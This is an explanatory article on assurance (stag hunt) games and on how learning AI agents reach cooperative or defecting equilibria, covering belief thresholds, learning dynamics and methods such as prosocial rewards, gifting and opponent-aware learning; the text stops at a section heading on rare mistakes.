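# How populations of AI agents settle on cooperation or defection in assurance games

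## The assurance game and its two stable outcomes

In an assurance game, everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does badly. Each participant therefore needs some assurance that the others will cooperate before cooperating makes sense. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, also call the game a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. They have used it to model trade, teamwork and the mutual suspicion of states. The game applies to AI agents too, software systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, when many of them interact and adjust to the results. A population of such agents can settle into general cooperation or general defection. In either state, no agent gains by changing its behavior alone, so defection can persist even though every agent would be better off if all cooperated.

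### From a story to a payoff table

In *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754), Rousseau imagined a group of men hunting a deer. Each knew that he had to stay at his post, but a man who saw a hare pass within reach would go after it without scruple. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *The Stag Hunt* (2001) that Rousseau left open what a hare is worth, what a share of the deer is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed.

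In Skyrms's version, two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Each cell in the table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag is the cooperative, risky action, and Hare is the safe, defecting one. The game also applies outside hunting. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, uses the same table for David Hume's example of two men in a rowboat. If both row, they get the best result, but if only one rows, the boat goes in circles and he has wasted his effort.

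A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The table has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. If both play Stag, a player who changes to Hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both play Hare, a player who changes to Stag gets 0 instead of 3. If one plays Stag and the other plays Hare, either would gain by matching the other, so this is not an equilibrium.

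### The belief threshold

Which action is better depends on how likely the partner is to play Stag. Write *a* for the payoff of Stag against Stag, *b* for Hare against Stag, *c* for Stag against Hare and *d* for Hare against Hare, and let *p* be the probability that the partner plays Stag. Stag then pays *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and Hare pays *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Stag is the better choice when

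*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*),

that is, when *p* exceeds

*p*\* = (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

In the example, *a* − *b* is 1 and *d* − *c* is 3, so the belief threshold is *p*\* = 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. A player who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of meeting a Stag player should still play Hare.

A player who chooses Stag over Hare gains 1 if the partner cooperates and loses 3 if not, so Stag is the better choice only when the odds of cooperation are better than three to one. Raising the payoff from a joint hunt lowers this threshold. If a joint hunt paid each player 6 instead of 4, *p*\* would fall to 0.5.

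At exactly 0.75, both actions yield 3 on average. The game therefore has another Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks Stag at random with probability 0.75. This equilibrium is unstable because Stag becomes better for every player if they think others are slightly more than 0.75 likely to pick it, and Hare becomes better if they think that is slightly less likely.

### Two ways to rank the equilibria

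John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book on choosing between equilibria sets out two standards for comparing them. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Here, that equilibrium is both playing Stag, which gives each player 4, compared with 3 when both play Hare. Risk dominance concerns what a player stands to lose by guessing wrong. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, Stag yields 2 on average and Hare yields 3, so Hare is risk-dominant. Equivalently, Hare is risk-dominant when the threshold *p*\* is above one half.

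The two standards therefore select different equilibria. Under a third rule, maximin, each player chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In every stag hunt that action is Hare, however valuable the stag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such caution suits games against an opponent who wants to harm the player. A partner in a stag hunt may be happy to see the other do well.

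Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew the justification was open to question, and Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. The usual argument for payoff dominance is that players who could talk would persuade each other to play Stag, and because they know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality. They ask whether the reader would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger takes a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. The bet has a positive expected value only if the probability that the stranger accepts is above 0.9, and they suspect many people would hesitate even after talking with the stranger.

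Experiments have not settled the matter. Van Damme and Carlsson cite a 1990 study by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil as evidence that people often fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium, while Skyrms cites the same study as evidence that people will hunt stag even when it is risky. Each standard describes a property of the payoffs and does not by itself explain what a particular group of players does.

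### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Discussions of cooperation more often start from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). There is therefore no threshold of confidence in the partner above which cooperating becomes the better choice, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

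A small change of circumstances can separate the two games. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, seats his rowers side by side with one oar each, which makes a stag hunt. Give each man a pair of oars, so that either could bring the boat home alone, and take away the hot dinner that made them want to hurry, and each would rather leave the rowing to the other. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives a numerical version. It keeps the payoffs 3, 1 and 0 and varies only the reward for defecting against a cooperator. Below 3 the game is a stag hunt, and at 3 it turns into a prisoner's dilemma. (The paper also describes mutual defection as the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt in general. With these payoffs that is true only when the reward for defecting is above 2.)

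Repetition can have the opposite effect, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with a fixed probability δ. Suppose also that each player must follow one of two rules, either cooperating until betrayed and then defecting for good, or always defecting. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected totals are as follows.

| Own rule | Partner's rule | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
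|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | Cooperate until betrayed | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | Cooperate until betrayed | 6.5 | 14 |
| Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect | 1.5 | 9 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 2.5 | 10 |

At δ = 0.6, the players expect to play 2.5 rounds. Two cooperators each earn 3 a round, for a total of 7.5. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 in the first round and 1 a round for the remaining 1.5 rounds, for a total of 6.5. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, and defecting is still the best reply to a defector, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. Its belief threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

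At δ = 0.9 the threshold drops to 1/(16 + 1) = 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Trusting a defector lowers an agent's payoff by 1 at both values of δ, because the cooperator loses out only in the first round. But cooperating with a cooperator yields 16 more than exploiting one, compared with only 1 more at δ = 0.6. For any δ above 1/2 the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), and for any δ below 1/2 the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. These figures also depend on the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Skyrms gets a stag hunt at δ = 0.6 with a threshold of 2/3.

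Honouring an agreement can have the structure of an assurance game. Someone who keeps his word as long as the other side does is cooperating until betrayed, and someone who breaks it whenever that pays is always defecting. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes answered a character he called the Foole, who held that breaking a covenant may be reasonable, by arguing that nobody would knowingly accept a covenant-breaker as a partner afterwards. Skyrms reads this as an argument from repetition and notes that it persuades only someone who believes that the others are not Fools too. In a population where everyone breaks agreements, keeping one is wasted effort. Repetition therefore makes general honesty an equilibrium, but general defection remains one as well.

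The two-rule table assumes that each player notices a betrayal and never forgives it, but real agents have many more rules available. The online essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that once players can react to history, there are multiple equilibria, different players prefer different ones, and they may not reach an equilibrium at all. The pure stag hunt leaves out this conflict of interest because everyone in it ranks the two outcomes the same way.

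### More than two players

Many joint efforts need a minimum number of participants rather than a single partner. Suppose *N* players choose at the same time. Hare yields 3 as before, and Stag yields 4 if at least *M* players choose it and 0 otherwise, where *M* is at least 2. Again there are exactly two equilibria in which no player randomizes: everyone plays Stag, or everyone plays Hare. Van Damme and Carlsson prove this for a wider class of games. If fewer than *M* players choose Stag, any who do would gain by switching to Hare. If *M* or more choose Stag, anyone playing Hare would gain by switching to Stag.

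The trust that Stag requires now depends on *M*. Suppose there are ten players, and each of the other nine plays Stag independently with the same probability. A player should choose Stag only if the chance that at least *M* − 1 of the others will play it exceeds 75 per cent. If six of the ten must play Stag for the hunt to succeed, each of the others must be about 61 per cent likely to play it. This rises to about 80 per cent if eight are needed and about 97 per cent if all ten are. Hume noticed this difficulty when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand can hardly do so.

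Van Damme and Carlsson compared several methods of choosing between the two equilibria and found that they all agree for two players but generally all differ from one another in larger groups. One of them, Werner Güth's, gives the same answer regardless of group size. By Harsanyi and Selten's definition, if a hunt needs every member, Hare is risk-dominant in a large enough group, however little a hare is worth.

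All this assumes that players who stay out get no share of the stag. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, studied the case where they do. If at least *M* players contribute, the whole group divides the multiplied contributions equally. Their simplest example is three people in a boat that needs two rowers. Each person does better to row if only one of the others is rowing, and to sit back if both are. Where a contributor's own share of the extra benefit is less than what they contributed, a large population can end in universal defection if few players cooperate at the start, or in a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders if more do. Whether a joint effort is a true stag hunt therefore depends partly on whether the participants can keep others from sharing in the result. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds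 encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, found that when the cost of taking part is high enough, more cooperation evolves at low and high thresholds than at those in between.

### Convention, path dependence and lock-in

When a whole population plays the game, each equilibrium is a possible convention, meaning a pattern of behaviour that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do, even though another pattern could have held instead. The definition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1996) calls conventional behaviour "customary, expected and self-enforcing". In standard examples, such as greeting people with a handshake or a bow, either custom works. In the stag hunt, the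 convention of playing Hare is worse for everyone than the convention of playing Stag, but it is also self-enforcing, because a lone Stag player among Hare players gets nothing.

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on early events as well as on payoffs and learning rules. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) uses the term more narrowly, for processes in which the order of past events matters. He distinguishes processes in which history affects the long-run distribution of outcomes from those in which it may affect only what happens in a given period. In his example of the second kind, eligible men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office, so who sat in one period depended on who had sat before, but over time each man held the seat about equally often. Page also separates early path dependence, in which early chance events shift the odds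 of later outcomes but need not determine them, from the sensitivity to starting conditions that chaos theory describes.

Lock-in means that a convention persists over the period of interest even though everyone would be better off with another. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In this model, chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily reverse the result. Similarly, the members of a population that plays Hare may all know that they would do better if everyone played Stag, but Hare is still the better choice for each of them while fewer than three in four of the others play Stag.

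An observer cannot predict from the payoff table alone which convention a population will reach. Skyrms complains that rational-choice theory also fails to explain how Hare players would come to change their beliefs about one another. The outcome must instead depend on what the agents believe at the start, how they learn, whom they meet and what they remember, or on occasional mistakes that, given enough time, can tip a population from one convention to the other.

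## How starting points and learning rules decide the outcome

Each learning agent reacts to what the others have been doing, rather than comparing the two equilibria and picking one, and its reaction changes what the others see next. The outcome depends on where the population starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. Much of the research on learning in stag hunts measures the size of the Stag basin or looks for ways to enlarge it.

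### Best-response learning

The simplest learner plays whichever action has the higher expected payoff against the behaviour it expects. Suppose 100 agents meet at random and reconsider one at a time, after seeing how many currently play Stag. If 70 do, Stag yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average and Hare yields 3, so the first Stag player to reconsider switches. With 69 left, Stag yields 2.76, which gives the next one slightly more reason to switch. The switching continues until all 100 play Hare and receive 3 each. If 80 play Stag at the start, Stag yields 3.2, so the Hare players switch one after another until all 100 play Stag and receive 4 each.

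*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a version with two players who hold beliefs about each other. Each starts with a belief about how likely the partner is to play Stag, chooses the better action given that belief, and then moves the belief towards what the partner did. If both start above the threshold *p*\*, they play Stag and grow more confident that the other will play it again, whereas if both start below it, they play Hare and grow less confident.

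If one hunter starts above the threshold and the other below, the result depends on how they update their beliefs. Suppose the first is 95 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag, the second is 70 per cent sure, and each closes a tenth of the gap between its belief and what it has just seen. After one round the beliefs are 0.855 and 0.73. After two they are about 0.77 and 0.76, and both hunt stag from then on. If each closes half of the gap instead, with the same payoffs and starting beliefs, the beliefs are 0.475 and 0.85 after one round and about 0.74 and 0.43 after two, and both hunt hare from then on.

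### Replicator dynamics

Agents may also copy success without forming any beliefs. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describes a large population in which an action spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Write *x* for the share of Stag players. Stag earns 4*x*, Hare earns 3, and the average is 4*x*² + 3(1 − *x*). The share of Stag grows at a rate equal to *x* times the difference between Stag's payoff and the average, which simplifies to

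*x*(1 − *x*)(4*x* − 3).

The rate of change in the Stag share is −0.042 when the share is 70 per cent, so it falls, and +0.032 at 80 per cent, so it rises. The share does not change at 0, 75 or 100 per cent, but the 75 per cent mixture is unstable. Just below that threshold the share falls slowly, so the population can look almost stable for a while. At 30 per cent Stag, the share falls about nine times as fast as at 70 per cent.

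In this game, best-response learning and replicator dynamics have the same dividing point, as does any other rule that makes the action with the higher payoff more common in a randomly mixing population. The population settles on Stag only if more than 75% of agents start out playing it, so Stag's basin covers a quarter of the possible starting shares and Hare's covers the rest.

### Gradient learners

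Many reinforcement learners, programs that improve by trying actions and receiving rewards, use policy gradients. Such a learner keeps a probability for each action. It estimates how its expected reward would change if it shifted those probabilities a little, and then shifts them in the direction that raises the reward. Let two learners play Stag with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first expects a payoff of

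3 + *p*₁(4*p*₂ − 3),

so its gradient, the rate at which its payoff rises with *p*₁, is 4*p*₂ − 3. The second learner's gradient is 4*p*₁ − 3. Each becomes more inclined to hunt stag only while the other's probability is above 0.75.

Adding the two gradients shows whether the pair will end at Stag or Hare. If both learners adjust their probabilities of playing Stag directly and at the same speed, the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ changes at the rate 4(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − 6. It rises when it is above 1.5 and falls when it is below. Meanwhile the gap between the two probabilities closes. A pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.65 has a sum of 1.55. The first probability falls and the second rises faster, until both are above 0.75 and rise together. A pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.55 also draws together, but its sum is 1.45, so it ends at Hare.

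Each possible pair of starting probabilities is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The line *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1.5 cuts off a corner that has an eighth of the square's area. Two such learners with random starting probabilities therefore reach Stag 12.5 per cent of the time.

The line has a different shape for most neural networks, because they adjust a score that a softmax function then converts into a probability. This conversion slows down any learner that is already nearly certain, because the rate at which its probability changes is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*) twice. Suppose two learners start with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4 of choosing Stag. The sum is 1.39, so they would end at Hare if they adjusted probabilities directly. If they adjust scores, the first learner's probability moves about 400 times more slowly than the second's. The second climbs past 0.75 while the first is still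 nearly certain of Stag, so the pair ends at Stag. A learner that starts out nearly certain of Hare is just as slow to change. Whether learners adjust probabilities or scores can therefore decide which equilibrium they reach.

### What people do after the first round

Outcomes depend on early play in a similar way in laboratory experiments with people. In the 1990 study by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people played a minimum-effort game for ten rounds. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7. A person's pay rose with the lowest number in the group and fell with their own number, so each wanted to match the lowest choice. Each person earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Many people started high, but in a group of that size somebody nearly always started low, and no group's first minimum was above 4. Within a few rounds the minimum fell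 to 1 in every group and stayed there. When the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

The first round predicted the last more closely in a follow-up that the same economists published in 1991. Each person's pay depended on the group's median choice, which one cautious player cannot drag down, and the groups settled on their first-round median. Early play mattered in both experiments, but its effect depended on the rule for combining choices. In the earlier experiment, where pay depended on the group's minimum choice, a first-round minimum of 3 or 4 later fell to 1.

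In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three stag hunts to test whether the belief threshold alone explains where people end up. All three games had the same threshold, 0.8, but differed in how much a player lost by choosing the worse action. Groups ended up in the safe equilibrium more often when that loss was larger. Strict best-response learning, in which players respond as strongly to small payoff differences as to large ones, predicts the same path in all three games from the same first round. The results fit better with learners who respond more strongly to larger payoff differences, as in replicator and gradient dynamics.

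### Reinforcement learners in stag hunts

For artificial learners, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient finds Stag from random starting probabilities. Let ε be the gain from joining a Stag player, *a* − *b*, divided by the loss from hunting stag alone, *d* − *c*. If ε is below 1, the chance of reaching Stag is at most

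(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

In the running example, ε is 1/3 and the limit is 7/16, or about 44 per cent. This is the chance that at least one of the two learners starts at 0.75 or above. The exact figure for learners that adjust probabilities directly is much lower, at 12.5 per cent.

Tang and colleagues then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Each agent scored 4 when both hunted stag, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunted stag, and 1 when both hunted hare. The payoff for hunting stag alone was −5, −20, −50 or −100, which puts the belief threshold at about 0.86, 0.95, 0.98 or 0.99. Over ten training runs for each game, the agents rarely reached Stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew. In grid worlds and in the online game Agar.io, standard policy gradient always settled on an equilibrium with low payoffs, even with added exploration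 techniques.

In those experiments, agents lost heavily when they cooperated alone. Cooperation is more likely in a milder game. In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let two hunters choose a degree of commitment to the stag, from 0 (pure Hare) to 1 (pure Stag). A successful joint hunt was worth 3 and a hare 1.6, so the threshold is about 0.53 for hunters who commit fully either way. Each hunter's payoff was also reduced by an amount that depended on its commitment. From a grid of 81 starting points, ordinary gradient play reached the Stag equilibrium from 36 and the Hare equilibrium from 45. How often reinforcement learners fail at stag hunts depends on the payoffs and on the starting points that the experimenter samples, so a general claim that they fail would be too strong.

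An agent's attitude to risk can shift the threshold while the payoffs stay the same. A common way to model risk aversion, the entropic risk measure, values a gamble at −(1/*k*) ln E[exp(−*k* × payoff)], where E denotes the average and a larger *k* means more aversion. An agent that values Stag this way needs a belief of at least

(1 − *e*^(−3*k*)) / (1 − *e*^(−4*k*))

before it will hunt stag in the running example. With almost no aversion this is 0.75. It rises to 0.90 at *k* = 0.5 and to 0.97 at *k* = 1.

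Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, varied risk aversion in a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid, where two agents moved around, collected resources and then met to settle their payoffs. Two Stag players got 4 each, and Hare always paid 2. Agents with low risk aversion learned to hunt stag together, and the team's return approached 60. Agents with high risk aversion settled on Hare, with a return near 20. (In the experiments, low values of the parameter τ mean high aversion, the reverse of its role in the paper's formula for entropic risk.) The payoffs put the threshold at 0.5, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant for an agent indifferent to risk, although the paper calls Hare risk-dominant. A modest change in risk aversion could therefore be expected to tip the result in this game, and the effect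 may be smaller where the payoffs favour one side.

Gonzales and colleagues made each agent's partner take a fixed action with some probability instead of following what it had learned. As this probability rose, the cautious agents, which played Hare, kept most of their return, while the Stag players lost much of theirs. But these losses are measured against each agent's own undisturbed return. A Stag team that earns 60 can lose two thirds of it and still match the 20 that a Hare team earns when undisturbed.

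### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

A designer who controls only one of the two agents can still change what that agent maximises. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximises (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. At α = 0 it is selfish, and at α = 0.5 it gives both payoffs equal weight.

In the running example a joint hunt is still worth 4 to such an agent, and two hares are still worth 3. Hunting stag beside a Hare player is now worth 3α, because the partner gets 3. Hunting hare beside a Stag player is worth only 3 − 3α, because the partner goes hungry. Putting these values into the formula for the threshold gives

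*p*\* = (3 − 3α) / 4 = 0.75(1 − α).

With equal weights the threshold is 0.375, half of what it was. Equal weights halve the threshold in every stag hunt where Hare has a fixed payoff, so an agent with equal weights never needs a belief above one half to hunt stag, however dangerous it is to hunt alone.

Lowering one agent's threshold also helps its selfish partner, because the partner adjusts to what it sees. The figures below are for two gradient learners that adjust their probabilities directly.

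| Who gives equal weight to the partner | Thresholds | Sum of Stag probabilities needed | Random starts that reach Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| One | 0.375 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 38% |
| Both | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.75 | 72% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners in a game where hunting together earned 2, foraging earned 1 and the payoff for hunting alone varied. Making one agent prosocial, so that it also valued its partner's payoff, tripled the chance of success and worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also proved that if either player's α, the weight it gives its partner's payoff, is high enough, Stag is the only outcome that attracts the pair from starting beliefs strictly between 0 and 1. The prosocial agent ends up with a higher payoff of its own, so even a designer who cares only about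 that payoff has a reason to make the agent prosocial. The benefit carried over to several grid games and an Atari game.

The benefit of having a prosocial agent did not carry over reliably to larger groups. With five agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that a prosocial agent could greatly improve the result if it was at the centre of a star, where the others interacted only with it. When all five played with one another, even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help, because each agent accounted for only a quarter of every other agent's interactions, compared with all of its partner's in a pair. Several prosocial agents also sometimes failed to help in a game like that of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, where the lowest effort in the group decides the outcome, because extra effort by one member cannot raise a minimum that another member sets.

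An agent that weights its own and its partner's payoffs equally values hunting stag at 1.5 and hunting hare at 3 when the partner is certain to hunt hare. If the partner keeps hunting hare, the agent will bear some losses, but it returns to hare once it puts the probability that the partner will hunt stag below 0.375. At α = 1, where only the partner's payoff counts, the threshold is zero, so the agent hunts stag as long as it sees any chance that the partner will too. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against setting α that high, because in games that only partly resemble a stag hunt, a selfless agent may learn behaviour that is bad for both itself and the group.

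### Gifts

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to make agents care about others. Their method leaves agents selfish but lets each one, when it acts during training, give its partner a fixed amount of its own reward. An agent in the stag hunt can then choose Stag or Hare, each with or without a gift.

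An agent always does worse by giving a gift than by taking the same action without one, so in a single play no equilibrium includes gifts and the original equilibria are unchanged. Agents try giving while they are learning, then stop. Wang and colleagues nonetheless calculate that the option to give enlarges Stag's basin. They also report that agents trained with deep Q-networks, which learn an estimated value for each action, reached Stag more often when they could give. The penalties for hunting alone in their three test games correspond to belief thresholds of 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.92.

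Wang and colleagues suggest that gifts help by lowering the recipient's risk. A gift does reduce the loss from hunting stag alone. But in their single-play game the recipient gets the gift whichever action it chooses, so the gift adds the same amount to the payoffs for Stag and Hare and does not change the recipient's threshold. The benefit must come from how learning proceeds while gifts are still in use, so it may depend heavily on the learning algorithm. In repeated play, an agent could make its behaviour depend on whether it receives a gift, which would change incentives directly, but Wang and colleagues present only preliminary results for that case.

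Both agents need the option to give, but nobody has to force them to use it. If only one agent gives, it loses a little on each gift until it learns to stop. After that, it is an ordinary selfish learner, with the same chance of reaching cooperation as if it had never been able to give.

### Randomised rewards

Tang and colleagues propose training agents under altered payoffs when Stag is hard to find under the true ones. Their method draws the game's four payoffs at random, trains a pair of agents on the resulting game, and repeats this many times with new payoffs. Stag is easy to learn in some of these altered games. The designer then tests all the trained pairs in the original game, keeps the pair that does best, and trains it further there if necessary.

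If each attempt draws its payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1, *N* attempts provably find the Stag equilibrium with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^*N*. That is at least 92 per cent for five attempts and more than 99 per cent for ten, however risky the original game is. Plain policy gradient with random restarts needs more attempts as the risk grows.

The guarantee concerns the designer's search, and it holds only because the designer trains both agents. A Stag player trained this way still gets nothing when it meets a Hare player from elsewhere. As a partial remedy, Tang and colleagues train another agent against a varied set of the partners the search found. They don't tell the agent which partner it faces, so it must infer this from the partner's behaviour and adapt. Such an agent can cooperate with a cooperator and protect itself from a defector. The remedy fails in a one-shot encounter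 because the agent has no earlier behaviour to learn from.

### Anticipating the partner's learning

An ordinary gradient learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, while an opponent-aware learner accounts for the partner also learning and for how its own behaviour now affects what the partner does later. Researchers have worked on opponent-aware methods since at least 2018.

In the running example, suppose the second learner is about to change *p*₂ by a small step size η times its gradient, 4*p*₁ − 3. If the first learner raises *p*₁ slightly, the second learner's step grows by 4η times that increase. Each unit increase in *p*₂ raises the first learner's payoff by 4*p*₁. A first learner that accounts for this influence therefore adds 4η × 4*p*₁ = 16η*p*₁ to its gradient. This extra term is never negative, so it can only push towards Stag. With η = 0.05 and two such learners,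 the sum of Stag probabilities needed to reach Stag falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the share of random starts that reach it rises from 12.5 to 28 per cent.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested a more elaborate method, Meta-MAPG, which accounts for several future learning steps. It adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient, one for the agent's influence on its own later learning and one for its influence on the partner's. On a 21-by-21 grid of starting probabilities, ordinary policy gradient reached Stag from 27.0 per cent of the points and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 per cent. The gains were along the boundary between the two basins, where a small change in the direction of an update can move a pair of agents from one basin to the other.

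To find out which correction was responsible, Shcherbinin and colleagues ran four versions of the learner 100 times each. They used the stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Version | Stag hunt: runs ending in cooperation | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: runs ending in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With partner-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
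| With both | 42% | 37% |

The correction for the partner's learning accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt and nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma. With 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for 27 and 42 per cent overlap slightly, but other checks support the result. No point on the grid that led to Stag under ordinary learning led to Hare under the new method. Giving the ordinary learner larger steps did not help. A stronger correction enlarged the basin further, up to 62.8 per cent of the grid at the highest strength tested.

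If the correction stays on permanently, it can hold the agents slightly away from an equilibrium of the game, because it does not vanish there. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose applying it early and then fading it out, so that ordinary learning can bring the agents to the equilibrium. In their stag hunt, this worked about as well as leaving the correction on.

Neural networks gave much weaker results. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks have to divide the work of making soup, learners with the partner correction had the highest average return, but almost all of it came from one run out of 25, and the median run scored zero under every method. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection. The demonstration is convincing for small games whose basins can be drawn, but nobody has yet shown that it extends to the large networks people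 would deploy.

In these comparisons both agents follow the same rule, but the running example suggests that adding the extra term helps even if only one agent does it. With η = 0.05, about 21 per cent of random starts lead to Stag when only the first learner adds the term, compared with 12.5 per cent when neither does and 28 per cent when both do. This works only if the partner is also learning. If the partner's behaviour is fixed, the first learner cannot influence it, and a learner that assumes it can will hunt stag alone for longer than it should.

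### Rules that steer the whole group

A designer who controls every agent can use stronger methods. Mahesh and colleagues changed how their two hunters turn gradients into steps. In ordinary gradient play, each hunter moves only according to its own gradient. In the modified version, a matrix that the paper calls a metric mixes and rescales the two gradients in a way that varies from point to point. Both gradients are zero at each equilibrium, so mixing them does not move the equilibria. But it can make Hare repel nearby paths that it used to attract. With this change, the hunters reached Stag from all 81 starting points, compared with 36 before.

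To use the method, the designer has to know where both equilibria are and how each hunter's incentives respond to the other's choice, and both hunters have to follow the joint rule. Mahesh and colleagues prove that in this game no rescaling that each hunter applies only to its own gradient can make Hare unstable, so the method does not work if only one hunter adopts it or if the two act separately. The test game is also unusual, because one hunter's stake in the hunt is 1 and the other's is 0.015. The method needs unequal stakes here because, by the paper's first lemma, it cannot destabilise an attracting equilibrium where the two players affect each other's incentives equally, as two hunters with the same stake would.

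Other rules need less knowledge of the game but take longer to work. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) adapts learning rules that economists and engineers designed for simple games to games that unfold over many steps. At each stage, the program estimates the long-run value of each action, treats those estimates as the payoffs of a simple game, and applies the chosen rule to them. The rule then favours the same kind of equilibrium in the larger game as it does in simple games. Not every rule favours the better outcome. In the running example, log-linear learning, in which agents usually choose the better action but sometimes err, favours Hare.

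One of the learning rules that favour Stag gives each agent a mood. A content agent repeats its last action and very rarely tries another. A discontented agent picks actions at random. After any change, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − *r*), where ε is a small number and *r* is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If the payoffs of the running example are divided by 4 and ε is 0.0001, two agents that happen to play Stag together each have a reward of 1 and are certain to be content. Two Hare players each have a reward of 0.75 and become content with a probability of 0.1. Agents therefore settle on Stag more easily than on Hare. As ε shrinks towards zero, the group spends almost all of its time at the outcome with the highest total payoff in the long run.

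This guarantee holds only if every member follows the rule. An agent that follows it beside a permanent Hare player will mostly settle on Hare, because hunting stag alone gives a reward of 0 and almost never makes it content. It then does no worse than its partner, but the group can no longer reach Stag. Even when every member follows the rule, the guarantee doesn't specify how soon the group will reach Stag. It depends on agents occasionally abandoning an action that has been working well, and the smaller ε is, the longer they take to do so.

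## How rare mistakes move a population between conventions

Under best-response learning, a population that has reached all-Hare or all-Stag never leaves it. But agents sometimes switch at a loss to themselves, because they make a mistake, experiment, or come from elsewhere and don't know the local convention. If enough of them do so at about the same time, the best response changes for everyone else, and the population crosses into the other basin of attraction. Two papers published in 1993 showed that such mistakes, however rare, can determine where a population spends its time in the long run, regardless of where it starts.

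### Counting the mistakes

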